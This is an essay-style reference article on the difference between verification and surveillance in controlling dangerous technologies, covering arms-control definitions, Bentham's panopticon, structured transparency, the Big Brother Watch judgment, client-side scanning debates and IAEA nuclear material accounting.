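# Verification and surveillance in the control of dangerous technologies

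## What verification and surveillance are

Verification is gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps a specific rule. Surveillance is the systematic observation of people or organisations to influence, manage or police them, whether or not the observer is looking for a particular breach. An inspector is doing verification when they count the sealed containers in the store at a declared nuclear plant and compare the total with the operator's books. A government would be carrying out surveillance if it made every citizen wear a camera and searched the footage for signs of dangerous behaviour, a scenario close to one the philosopher Nick Bostrom has imagined.

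Verification and surveillance both matter for controlling dangerous technologies, because a ban on nerve gas or on secret bomb programmes is worth little if nobody can tell who is breaking it. "Verification" has the better reputation, so backers of an intrusive scheme have a reason to use that word, and opponents of a modest scheme have a reason to call it surveillance. It therefore helps to start from what specialists in each field mean by the terms.

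### Two definitions

Arms control has a fairly settled definition of verification. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and the London research centre VERTIC, defines it as gathering and analysing information to judge whether parties comply with an agreement. A panel of government experts reporting to the United Nations (2007) used almost the same words, but added that the obligation being verified may also come from a body such as the Security Council. Under that definition, a state can face verification of a rule it neither helped write nor consented to.

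The standard definition of surveillance comes from the sociologist David Lyon, who describes it in *Surveillance* (2022) as "focused, systematic and routine attention to personal details" for purposes of influence, management, protection or direction. Protection belongs on that list because the French root means "to watch over" and, as Lyon notes, people have long used surveillance against disease and attack as well as for control.

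Verification starts from an obligation and ends in a verdict on it. Lyon's definition requires neither, and nothing in it tells the watcher when to stop. It also concerns persons, whereas the parties in arms control are normally states. (The wording at the top of this section stretches to organisations, since companies turn up in several of the cases.)

The definitions still overlap. UNIDIR has compared treaty checks with everyday ones, such as the inspection of train tickets and tax declarations. A tax audit fits both definitions. The auditor verifies a tax return, which is a declaration in the treaty sense, and also pays systematic attention to someone's personal details in order to influence behaviour.

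Usage doesn't reliably separate verification from surveillance either. In *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues call the seals and cameras that nuclear inspectors leave behind "containment and surveillance measures", the usual term in their field. The teaching text *Verification and implementation* classes satellites, seismic sensors and radiation detectors as "monitoring and surveillance". Lyon reports that some writers on the workplace use "monitoring" and "surveillance" interchangeably, though those who prefer "surveillance" tend to be interested in power and resistance, and those who prefer "monitoring" in whether the checking works.

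### How verification works

A full verification system has five steps.

1. **Rule.** The parties write down what they forbid or limit, precisely enough that an outsider could recognise a breach. A total ban is nearly always easier to check than a ceiling, because a single banned missile proves a violation, while under a ceiling somebody has to count them all. According to UNIDIR and VERTIC, this encouraged the negotiators of the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty to abolish a whole class of missile instead of keeping a few.
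2. **Declaration.** Each party states formally what it holds or does. In the handbook's example, a state bound to cut its troops by a tenth each year declares a starting figure of 35,000. Its next annual declaration should then read 31,500.
3. **Observation.** Inspectors, instruments or satellites collect evidence to set against the declaration. In stronger systems they also look for things the party left out.
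4. **Judgement.** Somebody decides whether the evidence amounts to compliance. An international body may do the checking, but the United Nations panel left ultimate responsibility for the assessment with the states themselves.
5. **Response.** If the breach was an honest mistake, advice and technical help may be enough. For deliberate breaches the panel listed stronger measures, up to action by the Security Council, and it held that verification deters only where consequences are clear and assured.

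The fourth step requires judgment. In *Conclusion*, a chapter on the verification of arms control agreements, Krass argues that the hardest problems are political and psychological, and that verification is fundamentally subjective. Practitioners also accept less than certainty. The handbook's test is whether the system has a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation in time for the other parties to act. What counts as significant depends partly on how much the parties trust each other.

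Most of the terms describe the third step. Routine inspections follow a schedule that the host knows in advance. Short-notice and random inspections are harder for the host to predict, but neither kind implies an accusation. A challenge inspection does imply one, because one treaty party requests it at short notice for a place it suspects in another party's territory. Under some treaties a challenge inspection goes ahead unless a treaty body votes to stop it, and under others it needs a vote in favour. UNIDIR and VERTIC found that states had seldom used the procedure.

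States also check one another's compliance from a distance using "national technical means", which are their own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence. According to the handbook, the phrase is also a euphemism for everything a state's intelligence services can find out. Even so, SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, placed unlimited on-site inspection, not these remote methods, at the most intrusive end of its scale.

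On-site inspectors see more than they need to. An inspector sent to a military base to look at one weapon will pass others on the way, and one checking a chemical factory for poison gas will mostly see lawful commercial processes. The usual remedy is managed access, a set of rules that lets the site's owner cover equipment, switch off certain computers or confine inspectors to certain rooms, provided that the inspectors can still get their question answered.

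### Bentham's prison and Foucault's reading of it

The usual image of surveillance without such limits is the circular prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham described in *Panopticon*, a series of letters written in 1787. He based it on a plan by his brother Samuel. The cells line the outer wall, and the inspector's lodge stands at the centre. Each cell has a window on the outside and an open iron grating on the inside, so daylight shows the prisoner clearly to anyone in the lodge. Blinds cover the lodge windows, and partitions inside the lodge block light that might show whether anyone is there. Bentham's sample building was 100 feet across and had 48 cells on each floor.

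Ideally, the inspector would watch every prisoner all the time. Since that is impossible, the blinds are meant to achieve the next best thing, which is that each prisoner always has reason to think he is being watched and can never be sure that he isn't.

Later accounts of the plan tend to leave out two parts. First, Bentham did not expect prisoners to go on believing they were watched unless they often were. They would try small offences, then larger ones, and learn whether the inspection was loose or strict. He therefore wanted each prisoner actually observed for as much of the time as possible. Second, the keepers were to be visible too. The head keeper could see every subordinate at work, and members of the public, a "great open committee of the tribunal of the world", could walk in and look. Today "panopticon" usually means monitoring of everyone by unseen watchers, which is harsher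 than what Bentham proposed. Bentham tried for years to build the prison in England and failed.

The building owes much of its modern fame to the French philosopher Michel Foucault. In *Discipline & Punish* (Foucault, 1995, translated from the 1975 original), he summed up its principle as power that is "visible and unverifiable". Prisoners can always see the tower but can never check whether anyone is in it. Because they know they may be watched, they police themselves, so the effect continues even when nobody is watching, and almost anyone can serve as the guard.

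Foucault contrasted the panopticon with the rules for a plague-stricken town at the end of the seventeenth century. An official locked the residents into their houses and went down the street every day, calling each of them to the window by name. Anyone who left without permission faced death. These measures were violent, but they were meant to last only as long as the emergency. Foucault saw the panopticon as a model that could spread to schools, factories and hospitals and remain in use permanently.

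Scholars dispute what Foucault took the mechanism to be. On the common reading, prisoners internalise the guard's gaze and police themselves. Gehring (2017) argues in *The Inverted Eye* that this misreads the chapter, and that Foucault was describing an arrangement that makes the observer, and eventually the gaze itself, unnecessary. Gehring adds that the panopticon is not a general model for understanding digital technology. Lyon's history of the concept of surveillance partly supports this last point. Lyon writes that surveillance began as the watching of bodies, then came to include sorting people into categories, and now rests largely on data, so an organisation can profile someone without any employee paying attention to that person. The profile can still determine how the organisation treats people, but if they do not know it exists, it cannot make them police themselves, which is the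 effect that made Bentham's prison famous.

### Why the line is hard to draw

Inspectors also rely on the obedience that comes from the mere possibility of being observed, so that effect does not distinguish surveillance from verification.

Suppose an inspectorate can visit ten of a hundred declared plants in a year. If it publishes the list in January, ninety managers know they won't be inspected until the next list. If it chooses the ten at random and gives no warning, all hundred plants face a one-in-ten chance of a visit, and the inspectorate makes no extra visits. UNIDIR and VERTIC recommend random inspection because it achieves the same deterrent effect with fewer visits. They also observe that even low levels of verification can deter, because a violator can't be sure of getting away with it. Bentham advertised the same saving for his panopticon, where a single inspector could watch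 a larger number of prisoners. The UN panel's insistence on assured consequences also parallels his worry about prisoners who test the system. But uncertainty about when one is being watched is too broad a test for calling a system panoptic, since it would also include ticket inspections on trains.

Inspection deters the plant manager in the same way that being watched deters Bentham's prisoner, but the two situations differ in how much the watcher may see and for what purpose. The manager does not know when the inspector will come but does know what the inspector will ask. Managed access can keep much of the rest hidden, whereas Bentham's prisoner had "every muscle of the face exposed to view".

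Continuous watching and secrecy do not distinguish surveillance from verification either. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes the thirty American inspectors who lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate. The paper calls this "institutionalized, bilateral surveillance", but it was also verification, since the inspectors were there to establish whether banned missiles were coming out. National technical means of verification are largely secret, yet several treaties between Washington and Moscow forbade each side to interfere with the other's.

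Any workable distinction between verification and surveillance has to rest on something else, such as the question being asked, what happens to the data, or the position of the watched party. One candidate is structured transparency, which means designing an information flow so that it reveals the answer to an agreed question and nothing else.

### Who is watched

The position of the watched party varies a great deal, and it matters whether that party is a state, an organisation or an individual.

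States are in the strongest position because they negotiate the terms, can usually object to particular inspectors, and often inspect in return. The handbook describes a rule of reciprocity, under which every government would like the greatest possible access to its rivals' affairs but is only likely to get it by accepting the same at home. The pattern is clearest in treaties between two parties. In a database covering 33 treaties, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that bilateral agreements relied on the parties' own inspectors 95 percent of the time. Multilateral agreements used inspectors from an international institution in about 47 percent of cases, because large numbers of states cannot easily coordinate inspections of one another.

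Organisations have less say. A chemical company's government signs the treaty that sends inspectors to the company's factory. The company bears the cost of hosting them, and a visit might expose its trade secrets or damage its reputation. It can lobby during the negotiations, and UNIDIR and VERTIC urge governments to involve industry early, but it has no right to inspect anyone in return.

Individuals have the least power over monitoring, since they seldom negotiate the terms on which others watch them and have no satellites of their own. Lyon's definition of surveillance starts with their personal details. Treaty bodies have mostly left monitoring individuals to national governments, and the UN panel noted that some governments have serious problems monitoring what individuals and private groups do on their territory. Security Council resolution 1540 of 2004 nevertheless requires every state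 to adopt criminal laws, export controls and border controls against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. As a dangerous technology comes within reach of small groups or single people, such controls have to extend to them.

The cases are ordered roughly by who is checked, from states to companies to individuals. Nuclear materials, the superpower treaties and the inspections in Iraq and Iran mainly concern states. Chemical and biological inspections also involve private companies, and the screening of DNA orders extends checks to those companies' customers. Pandemic tracing and Bostrom's proposal concern whole populations. Limits on AI development come last because the proposals cover all three groups, from governments and data-centre operators to the owner of a home computer.

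## Tests proposed for telling them apart

Four main tests could be used to distinguish verification from surveillance. They are based on what information gets out, whether the monitoring meets the standards of human-rights law, how much power the watched party keeps, and how easily someone could repurpose the system. Most of the people who devised them had other aims, such as sharing medical data safely or deciding a lawsuit. The tests therefore need some adapting, and none of them sorts every case correctly.

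### What information gets out

Computer scientists have worked out the most detailed test. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) defines structured transparency as the extent to which a system enforces standards, fixed in advance, about who may know what, when, and what they may do with the knowledge. One of its examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, whose handler learns whether a bag is safe and nothing else about its contents, while a guard who opens the bag sees everything in it.

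One test would count a check as verification if it answers the agreed question and discloses nothing else. The more it reveals beyond that answer, the closer it comes to surveillance.

Three problems make such narrow checks hard to build. The copy problem is that whoever receives information can usually copy it or use it for something else, and the supplier has no technical means of stopping them. The bundling problem is that one fact often comes with others. A driver's licence proves that its holder is old enough to enter a bar, but it also shows a name and address, and a date of birth cut out of the card would not be accepted as proof. In arms control, this problem produces the transparency-security trade-off, where access that proves compliance also shows an adversary what to target. The usual remedy is a trusted third party that sees everything and reports only the answer. This creates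 the recursive oversight problem, because someone must then oversee the third party, which knows more than anyone else.

*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) later added an "edit problem", which is that whoever stores information can alter it before handing it over, and the recipient can't tell. This matters a great deal in verification, because the party holding the records is often the one under suspicion.

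Trask and colleagues divide the solution into five components. One of their sample questions is what newborns in a city weigh on average. Suppose a researcher wants to know this and the hospitals hold the records.

- **Input privacy** lets someone process the records without reading them. With secure multi-party computation, for example, several computers each hold a meaningless fragment of the data and jointly produce the average.
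- **Output privacy** stops the researcher from working backwards from the average to a particular baby.
- **Input verification** lets the researcher confirm that the weights came from the hospitals, and from the right dates, without seeing the files.
- **Output verification** proves that the hospitals ran the calculation the researcher asked for, with no shortcuts or mistakes.
- **Flow governance** settles who can change the arrangement. If the hospitals, a funding body and a patients' group all have to agree, none of them alone can switch the question from birth weights to the mothers' drug tests.

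Output privacy is harder than it looks because averages that are harmless separately can together disclose one child's record. Suppose the hospitals report that 100 babies weighed 3.40 kg on average, and then that the same group without one baby averaged 3.41 kg. The totals are 340 kg and 337.59 kg, so the missing baby weighed 2.41 kg.

The standard defence is differential privacy, which adds random noise to the answers. It guarantees that including or leaving out any one record changes the probability of any given answer by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is a small number the designers choose. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.11. But the guarantee weakens with each answer, because the ε values add up. After ten such answers the factor can reach e (about 2.7), and after fifty it can reach e^5 (about 148).

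That arithmetic is one reason to ration questions. In *Security without Dystopia*, Eric Drexler, the researcher who suggested the name "structured transparency", proposes a "query budget" for monitoring systems. Drexler's main concern is the scale of abuse. An agency limited to fifty questions a month can follow up a few suspects but can't track a population. The essay's other controls include filters that refuse whole types of question, and time windows that open recent data for work on active threats while sealing older records. Overseers could also withdraw permissions after an abuse, and split a cryptographic key among several bodies so that a sensitive search needs more than one of them to agree.

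Drexler combines these controls in a sketch of a system for detecting plans for hijackings, bombs or bioterrorism. AI systems with access to rich sources of information work inside a sealed environment, follow any clue they find, and report only specific signs of a threat. Human investigators can ask a limited number of questions about particular cases. Substantial evidence of a serious threat lets them ask more, much as a subpoena would. Drexler says this could reliably rule out mass surveillance, but concedes that large systems would be complex, have more ways to fail and need to earn a great deal of trust.

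This design would probably still be surveillance. If the sources included ordinary people's messages, the system would still pay routine attention to personal details for the sake of protection, which is almost word for word how David Lyon defines surveillance. Software would do most of the reading, and investigators would see far less than they do with a wiretap. That would make the surveillance less harmful, but it wouldn't turn it into verification. Trask and colleagues themselves write of "privacy-preserving surveillance protocols" and don't treat the phrase as a contradiction.

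They also supply the best objection to using their framework as a test. They call the tools "morally agnostic" and add that one must always ask for whom an information flow is ideal. A government could ask which citizens attend a banned church, receive only a list of names, and satisfy all five components. A narrow answer is reassuring only when there was a legitimate reason to ask the question. The framework does capture how enormously two systems with the same targets and purpose can differ in what the watcher learns. That difference is why nuclear inspectors work under limits on what they may see and some screeners of DNA orders use cryptography to hide what the customer is buying.

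### What human-rights law allows

Judges assess legitimacy, which the computer scientists leave open. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and correspondence, and a state that interferes with either has to meet three requirements. Legality means that a publicly available law permits the interference and is clear enough for people to foresee how officials may use it. Necessity means that the measure is needed in a democratic society to serve a legitimate aim, such as national security. Proportionality means that the intrusion is not excessive for what it achieves. Britain's code of practice on interception told ministers to consider, among other things, whether the same information could reasonably have been obtained by less intrusive means.

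The leading application of these principles to mass monitoring is the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021). Journalists and civil-liberties groups brought the case after Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how British and American agencies collected communications. British warrants for bulk interception did not have toLname a person or premises. Officials chose the "bearers" (links carrying internet traffic) that seemed most likely to carry foreign communications of intelligence interest. As far as the judges could tell, the British agency then intercepted everything that passed through them. Computers searched this material for "selectors", such as email addresses, to produce an index, and analysts could open only the items it listed.

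The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held that running a bulk interception regime, which can collect the messages of people who are not under suspicion, does not in itself violate the Convention. *UK surveillance regime* (2021), the registry's summary of the judgment, explains that states have wide discretion over the kind of system they need because they face international networks that communicate online and often escape detection. In return, they must provide "end-to-end safeguards". Officials have to assess necessity and proportionality at every stage, and an independent body has to authorise the operation at the outset. The operation must also be supervised while it runs and independently reviewed afterwards. The barrister Milford (2021) notes that states have less discretion over the safeguards, for which the judges set out eight criteria, than over the type of regime.

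The judges found unanimously that Britain had failed on three points. A government minister, rather than an independent body, had authorised the warrants. Applications for warrants did not list the categories of search terms. And analysts could use a search term tied to a particular person without anyone else in the agency approving it first. The judges also found too little protection for journalists' confidential material. But they accepted, by twelve votes to five, the rules under which Britain requested intercepted material from foreign agencies. The ruling concerned a law of 2000 that later legislation had already replaced.

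The judges attached "fundamental importance" to the categories of selectors, because these determine whose messages an analyst may read. On this view, how officials choose targets and who checks the choice matter more than the number of people watched.

Privacy campaigners disagreed about whether this was a victory. All Global News' *ECHR Calls for Safeguards Against Mass Surveillance* reported that Privacy International welcomed the new demand for prior independent authorisation, while Big Brother Watch promised to keep fighting until intrusive mass surveillance ended. The article also highlighted the dissent of Judge Pinto de Albuquerque, who warned that an electronic "Big Brother" could emerge in Europe. The Information Law and Policy Centre's commentary on the judgment, *Not So Grand* (2021), pointed out a more technical loss, that the court no longer treats access to collected data as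 "a separate and further interference" with privacy.

The legal test has a more basic weakness here, because it decides whether surveillance is permissible, not whether something is surveillance. If Britain repaired all three defects, its bulk interception would be lawful, but the agency would still be collecting the messages of people it had no reason to suspect. Proportionality also depends on the size of the threat, so the danger of an engineered pandemic could justify monitoring that no judge would accept for burglary. A state cannot invoke Article 8 on its own behalf against foreign inspectors, so the test is of little use for most arms control.

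### Who can answer back

A test based on power does apply to states. A party is in a very different position if it helped write the rule, may inspect in return and can dispute a finding than if it can only submit. At Apart Research's *Global South AI Safety Hackathon* in 2026, one team tried to measure this difference. It took 128 arms-control agreements from a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre in Sweden and coded each on three dimensions. Access is what the monitors may look at, recourse is whether the monitored party can dispute their conclusions, and burden is how much reporting and other work the agreement requires.

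The team found that monitors' access and the burden on the monitored rose almost together, but recourse, the right of the monitored to object, did not keep pace. Inspection and heavy obligations appeared mostly in bilateral agreements, while multilateral ones left more room for consultation but gave weaker powers to inspect. The team read this as a warning that any future international AI inspectorate might offer most countries a complaints procedure while a few kept the power to inspect and to define compliance.

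Specialists in verification tend to overlook recourse, the inspected party's right to dispute the result. Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026), working with the same centre's data, do not include it in their list of features that make verification strong, which covers the number of inspection mechanisms, the depth of access, who carries out the oversight, and whether inspections happen automatically or on request.

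Still, the hackathon result is weak evidence, since participants had three days from start to submission. Access and burden are also partly the same thing, because a clause that lets inspectors in also obliges the host to admit them. The two would rise together whatever the politics, and recourse, which needs its own clause, would seem to lag behind.

Few of the agreements have much oversight to code. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed 128 agreements from the same database, dating from 1817 to 2021, and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) counts 99 mechanisms of verified compliance in just 33 treaties. Any pattern in how inspection relates to recourse therefore rests on a few dozen cases.

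Much also depends on definitions. Tefera and colleagues reserve their top category for agreements under which an independent body can confirm what states report. They also cite the INF Treaty as part of the great age of independent inspection, but its inspectors were American and Soviet officials checking each other.

The most serious limit, which the team acknowledged, is that coding can establish that a mechanism exists but not whom it applies to. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty looks almost mild by its coded mechanisms, but in practice it subjects the states without nuclear weapons to inspection and leaves the arsenals of the recognised nuclear powers outside the same scrutiny. To address this, the team added two questions that its data could not answer: whether a regime rests on consent or coercion, and whether a state can leave without losing everything.

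Even with perfect data, recourse would be an unreliable way to tell verification from surveillance. British bulk interception was surveillance, yet citizens could complain about it to a special tribunal, which the European Court of Human Rights called a robust remedy. A strong right to object can also prevent verification, since a government suspected of hiding a weapon could dispute every request until it had moved the evidence.

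The better argument for recourse is that lopsided arrangements may not last. The hackathon team cited India, which rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory, built nuclear weapons and gained standing. This is only one example, and India also had to consider China, a nuclear-armed neighbour. Still, a treaty needs members, and governments have less reason to join one that gives them only duties.

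### Whether the question can change later

A system can check for something narrow on the day it starts and something broader a year later. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) makes this its central argument against client-side scanning, which means searching for forbidden material on people's own phones and computers instead of on a company's servers. Supporters present such scanning as a compromise because messages stay encrypted in transit and little or no information leaves the device unless the software finds a match.

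The usual version looks for known images of child sexual abuse. A child-protection organisation turns each image into a short fingerprint, called a perceptual hash, that still matches after small changes such as resizing. The phone's manufacturer delivers the list of fingerprints in a software update. The phone compares the owner's pictures with the list, and matches go to the manufacturer for further checks and then, depending on local law, to the authorities.

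Apple proposed the first production system of this kind in August 2021, and it could have reached more than a billion devices. It would have scanned only photographs that the owner was copying to Apple's cloud storage. Apple could add a fingerprint to the list only if child-safety organisations in two separate jurisdictions had supplied it. Apple would learn nothing until a device had produced about thirty matches. It would then see low-resolution copies of the matching pictures, run a second, secret fingerprint test on them, and pass them to a human reviewer. This was an impressive example of structured transparency, since somebody with no matching pictures would have disclosed nothing.

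Abelson and colleagues replied that the company, or a government pressuring it, could change every one of those limits. It could lengthen the list, lower the threshold, or extend the search from pictures to text and from cloud uploads to everything on the phone. The fingerprint of a protest photograph works in the same way as the fingerprint of an abuse image. Outsiders would struggle to notice a change of targets, because the law forbids publishing the target images and so nobody can openly check what the list contains.

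They pointed to precedents. From 2009 China required a program called Green Dam on all new personal computers. Its backers advertised it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for phrases such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned spiritual movement, and reported them to the authorities. Apple had given way to governments before, by moving its Chinese users' cloud data to centres controlled by a state-owned company and by removing an opposition voting app from its Russian store. They argued that the rule about two jurisdictions would not help much if Russia and Belarus submitted a list together.

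Abelson and colleagues accept some automatic monitoring if its purpose is properly limited, such as speed cameras that detect only speeding at one spot and photocopiers that refuse to copy banknotes. They also borrow a requirement from a study by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, that there be no practical way to repurpose a tool for mass surveillance, which a scanner on every phone fails to meet. Part of their reasoning is that warrants and wiretaps restrain governments because they are slow and expensive, and universal scanning would remove the expense.

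The fullest reply came from Levy and Robinson (2022), two technical directors in British intelligence, one of them at GCHQ, the agency that ran the bulk interception. In *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*, they wrote that they had found "no reason why client side scanning techniques cannot be implemented safely" in many situations, and stressed that this was not government policy. To stop the list from growing, they suggested that child-protection groups worldwide keep one consistent list. Cryptographic assurances, public attestation and private audits would show that the databases contained only abuse images. They thought the technical work was relatively simple, and the legal and policy work harder but soluble.

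They also pointed out that a scanner need not report its user to anyone. In one of their designs, a language model running entirely on a child's phone looks for signs of grooming, warns the child and suggests sending the conversation to a moderator. The child decides whether to report it. A manufacturer could remove that choice in a later update, but people would be far more likely to notice that than an addition to a secret list.

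The case for scanning also rests on the harm it is meant to reduce. In 2021, Britain's National Crime Agency received 102,842 reports from the American clearing house for child abuse material and passed 20,038 of them to local police forces. That year police arrested or interviewed more than 6,500 people over child abuse offences and safeguarded more than 8,700 children. Levy and Robinson could not trace how many of those results came from the reports. But much of the detection that produces the reports stops working when a company can no longer read its users' messages.

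Their proposal for the list works well against a rogue employee or a company acting in secret, but less well against a government that openly orders a second list or controls the auditors. Abelson and colleagues had already observed that even in a meaningful audit, the auditors have to trust that the target material is what it purports to be. The remaining dispute is mostly about how far to trust courts, companies and charities to refuse a government's demands, which is a political question.

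The argument from repurposing can apply too broadly. Almost any instrument has a second use, including a camera in a nuclear store, and a government strong enough to make Apple widen a scanner might also be strong enough to make it write one from scratch. A more useful test is how much easier a system makes abuse. A scanner already running on a billion phones makes abuse much easier, while a tamper-evident seal on a drum of uranium makes almost no difference.

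### Six questions for every case

These tests can give conflicting results for the same system, so they do not combine into a score. Apple's system, for example, disclosed very little but was easy to repurpose. The tests suggest six questions to ask about any monitoring scheme, and the British interception regime in the *Big Brother Watch* case provides an example of the answers.

1. **Who is watched?** It may be one declared site, every company in an industry, or the whole population. In the British case it was anyone whose traffic crossed a chosen link. That could include two people in Britain writing to each other, if their messages happened to travel through another country.
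2. **What question is asked?** "Is a container missing from this store?" has an answer that ends the inquiry. British ministers certified material for examination in phrases as broad as "material providing intelligence on terrorism", which the judges thought too imprecise to restrict anything much.
3. **What does the watcher learn?** A check may yield a yes or no, or it may expose a great deal besides. British analysts could open only indexed communications, but there they could read the content itself.
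4. **Who holds the data?** The hospitals in the birth-weight example keep their own records. The British agency collected the messages first and searched them afterwards, so the people who wrote them had to rely on its restraint.
5. **Who can contest a finding?** A right of appeal helps only those who know that there is something to appeal against. Britain's tribunal was open to complaints, but secret interception gives most of its subjects no reason to make one.
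6. **How easily could the system be turned to another use?** Some systems would need new equipment or a new law, and others only a change of settings. A British analyst who wanted to add a search term chose a reason from a drop-down menu and typed a justification, which an outside commissioner could inspect later.

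## Nuclear materials: counting uranium instead of watching people

The first detailed plan for controlling nuclear weapons was based on the judgement that inspectors alone would not be enough. In January 1946 the US government asked five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, to study how an international body might control atomic energy. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) replied within two months with *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*. It is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, who chaired the committee that appointed the consultants, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants' group.

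### Why inspection alone looked hopeless

In 1946, Barnard and colleagues unanimously rejected the obvious approach of outlawing the bomb, letting each country run its own nuclear industry, and sending inspectors to look for cheating. They reasoned that a civilian nuclear programme and a bomb programme are the same for much of their course. Both mine uranium, then either enrich it, which means raising the share of the easily split isotope uranium-235, or put it in a reactor, which turns some of it into plutonium. An inspector at an enrichment plant or reactor would see lawful work and have to guess what the owners meant to do with the product.

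Barnard and colleagues expected this to require very close watching. They cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant, a type of enrichment plant. The inspectors would have to check "individuals personally" as well as the accounts and instruments, and question people of any rank. They would also have to keep track of where scientists, many technologists and probably students were working. That would have been surveillance in David Lyon's sense, and Barnard and colleagues thought Americans would find it as obnoxious as anyone else would.

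They also doubted that such an inspectorate could stay competent. Nobody can look intelligently for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of, so the inspectors would have to know as much as the people they were inspecting. But scientists of that quality would not want a job auditing and looking for bad faith, which offered "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task".

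The most fundamental problem was rivalry. A government that suspects its neighbour of secretly building a bomb has a strong reason to start building one too, and every inspection is a public reminder of the suspicion. The consultants still considered inspection a vital part of any system, but they argued that something else had to reduce the inspectors' task first.

### The "red light"

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed taking the dangerous work away from governments. A new United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that made bomb material, and do all research on nuclear explosives. Individual countries could do other research and run the safer kinds of power reactor, under licence and with minimal inspection.

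If any country may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who finds a mine must still establish what the ore is for. An unauthorised mine is itself a violation if only the Authority may mine uranium. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* called the opening of such a mine a "red light", because nobody would need to wait for evidence of misuse. The same applied to an unauthorised reactor for making plutonium, whatever its builder said it was for. Inspectors would not have to judge intentions, so they would have much less reason to follow scientists around.

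The argument depends on uranium being the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium is useful only to somebody who already has a fair amount of uranium. Barnard and colleagues observed that protection would be vastly more difficult if atomic energy could be obtained from clay or iron, since a ban on unauthorised digging for clay would set off alarms everywhere.

The plan still required trust. Someone would have to search for hidden mines. A government could also seize the Authority's plants on its own soil. The consultants treated such a seizure as the clearest warning of all, but it would stop nothing unless other countries acted on it. They wanted the plants and stockpiles spread out to keep a strategic balance among nations. The recursive oversight problem would also have been extreme, because the Authority would have held the world's most dangerous materials.

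### Why Moscow refused

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a modified version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to veto it. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing the order, with all countries banning atomic weapons and destroying existing ones before working out the controls.

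The Soviet Union objected mainly to the timing. The Authority would take over raw materials first and explosives last, so the Soviet Union would have to open up its uranium deposits while the United States still had bombs. Acheson's committee stated in a letter attached to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs at the outset. One of the report's criteria was that if the scheme collapsed, a country "such as the United States" should still be relatively secure. Soviet leaders could easily have seen this as a plan to preserve the American lead.

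The Soviet government also expected the United States and its allies to hold a majority in the Authority, which would then have had power over part of the Soviet economy. Without the veto, the Soviet government could not have blocked punishment. Foreign officials surveying Soviet territory for uranium would also have learned a great deal that might help an enemy plan air attacks.

The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American proposals by ten votes to none in December 1946, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and a plan for owning the world's uranium could not work without Soviet consent. Baruch's demand about the veto probably made agreement harder, but it may not have been decisive, since Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945 and the first Soviet test followed four years later. In 1947 Gromyko offered periodic inspection of nuclear plants that stayed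 in national hands, with special investigations where there were grounds for suspicion. Washington considered this inadequate, for the reasons the consultants had given, although it resembles the system most of the world eventually accepted.

### What safeguards count

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, at first inspected only particular plants and materials that governments had placed under its safeguards. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required every member except the five recognised nuclear powers to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The IAEA set out the terms in *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153.

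Under these agreements countries keep their own enrichment plants and reactors, an arrangement the consultants had thought unworkable. Inspection became manageable because inspectors ask a narrower question, whether a bomb's worth of declared material has gone missing. The definition of diversion in INFCIRC/153 includes removal "for purposes unknown", so the IAEA does not have to prove what the missing material was for. This preserves part of the "red light", a warning that does not depend on proving intent, but the warning now comes later, once material is missing.

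The IAEA sets its targets by "significant quantities", the approximate amounts of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. Its safeguards glossary gives these as 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. How quickly the IAEA aims to detect a loss depends on how quickly a country could turn the material into bomb parts. The glossary estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, 1 to 3 months for plutonium still inside used reactor fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium.

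The basic method is bookkeeping. Each plant operator records what comes in and what goes out, and periodically measures what is there. The difference between the recorded stock and the measured stock is called "material unaccounted for". Suppose a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel starts a year with 100 kg, extracts another 800 kg and ships 820 kg. It should have 80 kg left. If the staff measure only 75 kg, 5 kg is unaccounted for.

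A gap does not necessarily mean theft, because some of the plutonium is in liquids and pipes, where nobody can measure it perfectly. The glossary's expected uncertainty for this type of plant is 1 per cent, or about 8 kg on the 800 kg extracted. A gap of 5 kg would be unremarkable, so a theft of that size could often go unnoticed. At large plants, accounting alone therefore cannot rule out the loss of a bomb's worth of plutonium. It works much better for whole fuel assemblies, because inspectors can count them and any gap calls for an explanation.

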